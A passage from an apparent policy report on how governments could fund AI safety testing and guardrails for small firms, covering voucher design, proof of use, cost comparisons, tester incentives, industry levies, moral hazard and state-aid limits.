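A government department is accountable to the public but can be slow. Firms and vendors complained that Help to Grow took too long to change, partly because decisions needed several approvals. Vendors would update a list of eligible tools faster, but they would have a reason to keep competitors off it. An independent technical body could avoid both problems if it had a fixed budget and published its reasons.

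Whoever runs the list, each entry should expire unless the product passes a new test. Old results can be very misleading, since a guardrail can do well on public prompts and badly on new ones. The operator could write new prompts every six months, keep them secret until the test and remove any product that scores below the required level. It could also suspend a product immediately if someone finds a serious flaw.

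Regular entry dates would help with the complaint that a list favours certain vendors, because a new company could apply at the next round of tests and every applicant would face the same prompts. Vendors would still influence what firms buy, since firms most often heard about Help to Grow from them. The comparison website should therefore show test results and prices for every approved product, including the free ones.

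### What share to pay

A subsidy of 100% makes testing free, but firms may then order tests they do not intend to use, and they have no reason to look for a cheaper tester. A subsidy of 50% gives firms a reason to care about the result and the price, but those with the least money may stay away. A sensible compromise is to cover a higher share of the cost for the smallest firms and cap the value of each voucher.

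The cost per additional purchase depends on how many firms would have bought the product anyway. In the Help to Grow follow-up survey, 25% of respondents said they would have. If that is right, a £2,500 voucher costs the government about £3,300 for each purchase it causes. The true cost could be higher, because only 9% of the firms contacted replied, and 15 of the 17 firms interviewed had joined the scheme to buy a specific product. If half of firms would have bought the product anyway, the cost would be £5,000.

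Small details can also change the share a firm pays. British sales tax, or VAT, applied to the full price of the software, not the discounted price, so a firm that couldn't reclaim the tax would pay £3,500 for a £5,000 product instead of the £2,500 it might have expected.

### Proof of use

Under Help to Grow, vendors gave firms the discount and then claimed the money from the government, according to the scheme's guide for vendors, *Help to Grow*. This spares a small firm from paying the full price and waiting for a refund. But a sale doesn't show that anyone uses the product, and the scheme even counted a voucher as redeemed when a firm started a free trial.

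The government could ask for one of three kinds of proof:

- An invoice is cheap to check but shows only that money changed hands.
- A usage record, such as the number of messages a guardrail checked last month, shows that the tool is on. It doesn't show that anyone reads the alarms.
- A repeat test shows whether the firm fixed the faults from the original test, but costs more.

Repeat tests may be affordable when software runs them. HiltLock, which sells automated red-teaming, says a repeat run marks each earlier fault as fixed, still failing or worse. A voucher could pay most of its value after the original test and the rest after the repeat. To receive the final payment, the firm should have to run the repeat test but not get a perfect score. If a perfect score were required, the firm would have a reason to hire a tester who finds little.

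### When support ends

Help to Grow's subsidy lasted 12 months, and a few firms said facing the full price afterwards put them under financial pressure. Permanent support avoids this but commits the government to paying for tools that firms might eventually be willing to buy themselves. Reducing the government's share each year makes the change less abrupt. If a monitoring service costs $2,000 a year and the government pays 75%, then 50%, then 25%, it spends $3,000 over three years. That is the same as paying half throughout, but the firm's bill rises by $500 when the subsidy ends instead of $1,000.

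A subsidy for testing is harder to end on a schedule, because a test result stops applying when the system changes. A firm can't buy a full test every time its provider updates the model, so a government could subsidise the first full test and then keep funding cheap automated repeats.

Firms that rely on shared software need someone to maintain it for as long as they use it. A government that plans to stop paying for this maintenance should first find another maintainer and give users at least a year's notice.

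### Free software or vouchers

Suppose shared software costs $30 million a year and vouchers cover half the price of a $5,000 test. Each voucher costs $2,500, so the two options cost the same if 12,000 firms a year use vouchers. Vouchers cost more than shared software if more firms than that use them.

Published prices for AI testing vary so widely that this number could be ten times higher or less than half as high. A *Services Rate Card* (2026) on a British government marketplace lists AI penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, at £1,600 a day. Somniac Security charges £900 to £1,500 a day for AI security work. In Singapore's airport project, one tester spent about 50 hours, which would cost £10,000 at £1,600 a day. HiltLock charges $500 for an automated run, with human checking extra. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* (2026), a seller's guide, gives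 an average of $18,300 for ordinary penetration tests, which are only roughly comparable.

The table converts pounds at $1.30 and assumes that vouchers cover half the price.

| Test | Price | Firms a year at which vouchers cost $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| HiltLock's automated run | $500 | 120,000 |
| The illustration | $5,000 | 12,000 |
| 50 hours at £1,600 a day | $13,000 | 4,600 |
| Average ordinary penetration test, from Synack | $18,300 | 3,300 |

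Some testing is far beyond a small firm's budget even at half price. In 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded a £160,750 contract for red-teaming with human experts. Advai lists its testing platform at £30,000 a month. The typical AI budget in the British adoption survey, £2,000 a year, would pay for about two days of access. A platform at that price makes more sense for a government, or for a chatbot seller that tests on behalf of all its customers.

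The $30 million figure for software is also uncertain. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018. If the software cost that much, $2,500 vouchers would be more expensive once more than 1,200 firms used them. AI tools probably need more upkeep than web certificates, but $30 million would be generous for a small collection of tests and filters.

Voucher schemes also have fixed costs. TechRadar's *UK government software subsidy scheme is an unsurprising failure so far* reported that Help to Grow: Digital had cost close to £20 million, corrected from an original figure of £31.4 million. That is about £24,000 for each redeemed voucher. No voucher was worth more than £5,000, so at least £15.8 million must have gone on other things, such as building the website and promoting the scheme. If an AI voucher scheme cost $10 million a year to run, the number of firms in the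 illustration would fall from 12,000 to 8,000.

Vouchers can pay for skilled help that software doesn't provide. Singapore's pilot depended on human experts throughout, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from the country's Economic Development Board. But funding can't immediately increase the number of experts. Imperial College London found that skills gaps limit the supply of AI assurance in British defence and security. If small firms face the same shortage, a large voucher scheme might mostly raise testers' prices.

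A sensible design would give every firm the software and reserve vouchers for riskier uses. Shared software at $30 million and 2,000 vouchers worth $6,500 each would cost $43 million a year, before the cost of running the voucher scheme. Two thousand vouchers is more than twice the number that firms redeemed in the whole life of Help to Grow.

### Paying testers to look for faults

A tester paid the same fee for careful and careless tests has a reason to be careless. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to show why paying testers for each fault they find can fail to fix this.

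The model concerns private regulators that oversee companies developing advanced AI. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to work safely. Skipping safety work makes a company faster, so some companies will be careful only when they face a regulator with good detection.

Suppose careful work costs a regulator $1,000 more than careless work, and the government offers $1,200 per company. A careless regulator never detects anything. The table shows the regulator's gain when companies behave safely only under careful oversight.

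| Payment | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $200 | $1,200 |
| Bounty, paid only for catching unsafe behaviour | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Vigilant payment, taken back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour | $200 | $0 |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters the companies from taking risks, so it finds nothing to report and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to taking risks. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for keeping companies safe even when there is nothing to catch. In simulations where regulators and companies copied their more successful rivals, bounties produced almost no good regulators where they were needed, while vigilant payments produced many, though some regulators remained careless.

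The vigilant payment depends on companies responding to good oversight. If companies are unsafe regardless of oversight, even a careful regulator will often miss something and lose its payment. Very large payments can overcome this problem, but they also lead to strict oversight where risks are too low to justify slowing companies down.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the government always learns when a regulator has missed something. A real government would have to recheck the work. If it rechecked one test in five, a careless tester would keep the payment four times out of five. To make carelessness unprofitable, the payment would have to exceed $5,000, five times the extra cost of careful work. Taking away a careless tester's accreditation would be cheaper than raising the payment that much. A careless tester that risked losing $20,000 of future voucher work as well as the $1,200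 payment would lose $4,240 on average, more than the $1,000 it saves.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar approach on pollution auditors. Factories had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, these auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

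The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new system. The system assigned auditors at random, paid them 45,000 rupees from a common pool and had engineers recheck 20% of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. They became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was compliant, and pollution fell by 28%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the factories got them together.

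In an AI voucher programme, who should choose the tester depends on who will see the result. A travel agency that wants a private list of its chatbot's faults can choose its own tester, since a false pass would only waste its money. If the agency will show the result to an insurer or a large customer, it has a reason to prefer a lenient tester, so the programme should assign the tester. In either case, testers should get a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper test. Kalkar and colleagues would also pay in stages for completed work and pay nothing extra for finding more failures, which prevents testers from padding reports with trivial faults.

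### General taxation or an industry pool

General taxation suits tools that protect the public at large. A government can start spending as soon as its legislature approves the money, but it can stop just as quickly. UK Parliament's *Help to Grow Digital Correction PQ191588*, a letter from a minister, shows that Help to Grow was initially allocated £107 million for 2023/24 and £97 million for 2024/25, but closed before either year began.

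AI companies could instead pay into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a contribution of 0.05% of what a company invests in general-purpose AI, which it estimates would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. A company that invested $60 billion would owe $30 million, enough for the shared software in the illustration. The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors, and it would rotate them so that none grew too close to one company.

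This plan relies on companies agreeing to pay. Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make them pay, with fees that vary by company and a separate body to collect the money. They cite the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products, and the trust that Meta set up with $130 million for its Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals about Meta's content decisions. The trust keeps the money separate from Meta, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

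A levy raises the cost of AI, and companies will pass some of it on to their customers, including small firms. There is also little evidence on how well such pools work for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours arrangements in which insurers or regulators pay the auditors but acknowledges that the best model is unclear. The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for a pool, but the regulator there could also cut off a factory's electricity.

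An industry pool is well suited to funding assessments of the most advanced models, since their developers create the risk and profit from the product. Part of the pool could also fund shared test methods, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Taxpayers have a better reason to pay for vouchers, which help firms that did not build the models and protect customers who did not choose to use those models.

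### Should the largest developers receive money?

The largest developers don't need help to afford basic tools. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' yearly capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so a $3 million subsidy would be at most 0.016% of that. Vouchers should exclude these companies. In the economic models, support for one developer can also intensify a race, which is another reason for caution.

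The argument for paying AI companies is that only they can deal with certain risks, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon. The public might gain from paying for work on these risks if it would benefit everyone and the companies wouldn't do it otherwise.

A government can require safety work from a company that can afford it, so that the company bears the cost of the risk it creates. If a government wants to pay, it should buy a specific result that others can use, such as a logging feature that the developer switches on for every small customer. The contract can specify what the developer must deliver and let the government withhold payment if it doesn't. This also avoids a problem with research tax credits, which are hard to police because companies can relabel other work as research.

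### Greater risk-taking after protection

People who feel protected may take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard when someone else bears part of the losses, and safety engineers call the broader effect risk compensation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. If a system can easily undo an agent's mistakes, the developer may let the agent guess more often, leaving other people to deal with the constant corrections.

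A guardrail could have the same effect at the travel agency. Suppose it cuts harmful errors from 2% of conversations to 1%, and the agency then feels safe enough to let the chatbot handle 30,000 conversations a year instead of 10,000. Harmful errors would rise from 200 to 300 a year, even though each conversation is safer.

Injury claims in Ohio fell despite any carelessness that the equipment encouraged, which suggests that extra risk-taking need not cancel the benefit of protection. However, the problem may be worse with AI agents, because a firm that feels protected can expand an agent's powers in minutes, which a warehouse can't do with a lift table.

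The terms of a voucher can reduce this danger. They could require a firm to repeat the test before giving its chatbot a new power, such as issuing refunds. The test report should state what the tester did not examine, so that the owner doesn't mistake a pass for a general guarantee. Firms could also log mistakes they caught in time, as airlines record near misses, and review them before relaxing human checks.

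### One shared tool, one shared flaw

If 10,000 firms use the same free guardrail, an attacker who finds a way around it can use the trick on all of them. If the firms were split among ten guardrails of equal quality, the average firm would be no safer, but a single trick would probably work on far fewer firms at once.

The government could fund at least two guardrails from different developers and make them easy to swap. A firm with a riskier system could run two at once. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would get past both. In practice, more would get through, because developers often train guardrails on similar data, so the guardrails miss some of the same attacks.

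A flaw in a shared tool is also easier to repair, because one team can fix it for everyone. An AI programme would need a way to reach every user quickly, like the early-renewal system that Let's Encrypt built. It would also need an emergency reserve, which Kalkar and colleagues include in their proposed fund.

### State-aid limits

Many countries restrict subsidies that give chosen companies an unfair advantage. In the European Union, a government generally needs the Commission's approval for such aid, but small amounts are exempt, usually up to €300,000 per company over three years. A €2,500 voucher uses less than 1% of that limit, although any other small subsidies the company has received also count toward it.

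Toolmakers are more likely to reach the limit. A €10 million grant to one guardrail company could give it an advantage over its competitors. The government can reduce the legal risk by inviting any company to bid for the work, paying a market price and publishing the resulting software for everyone, including the losing bidders.
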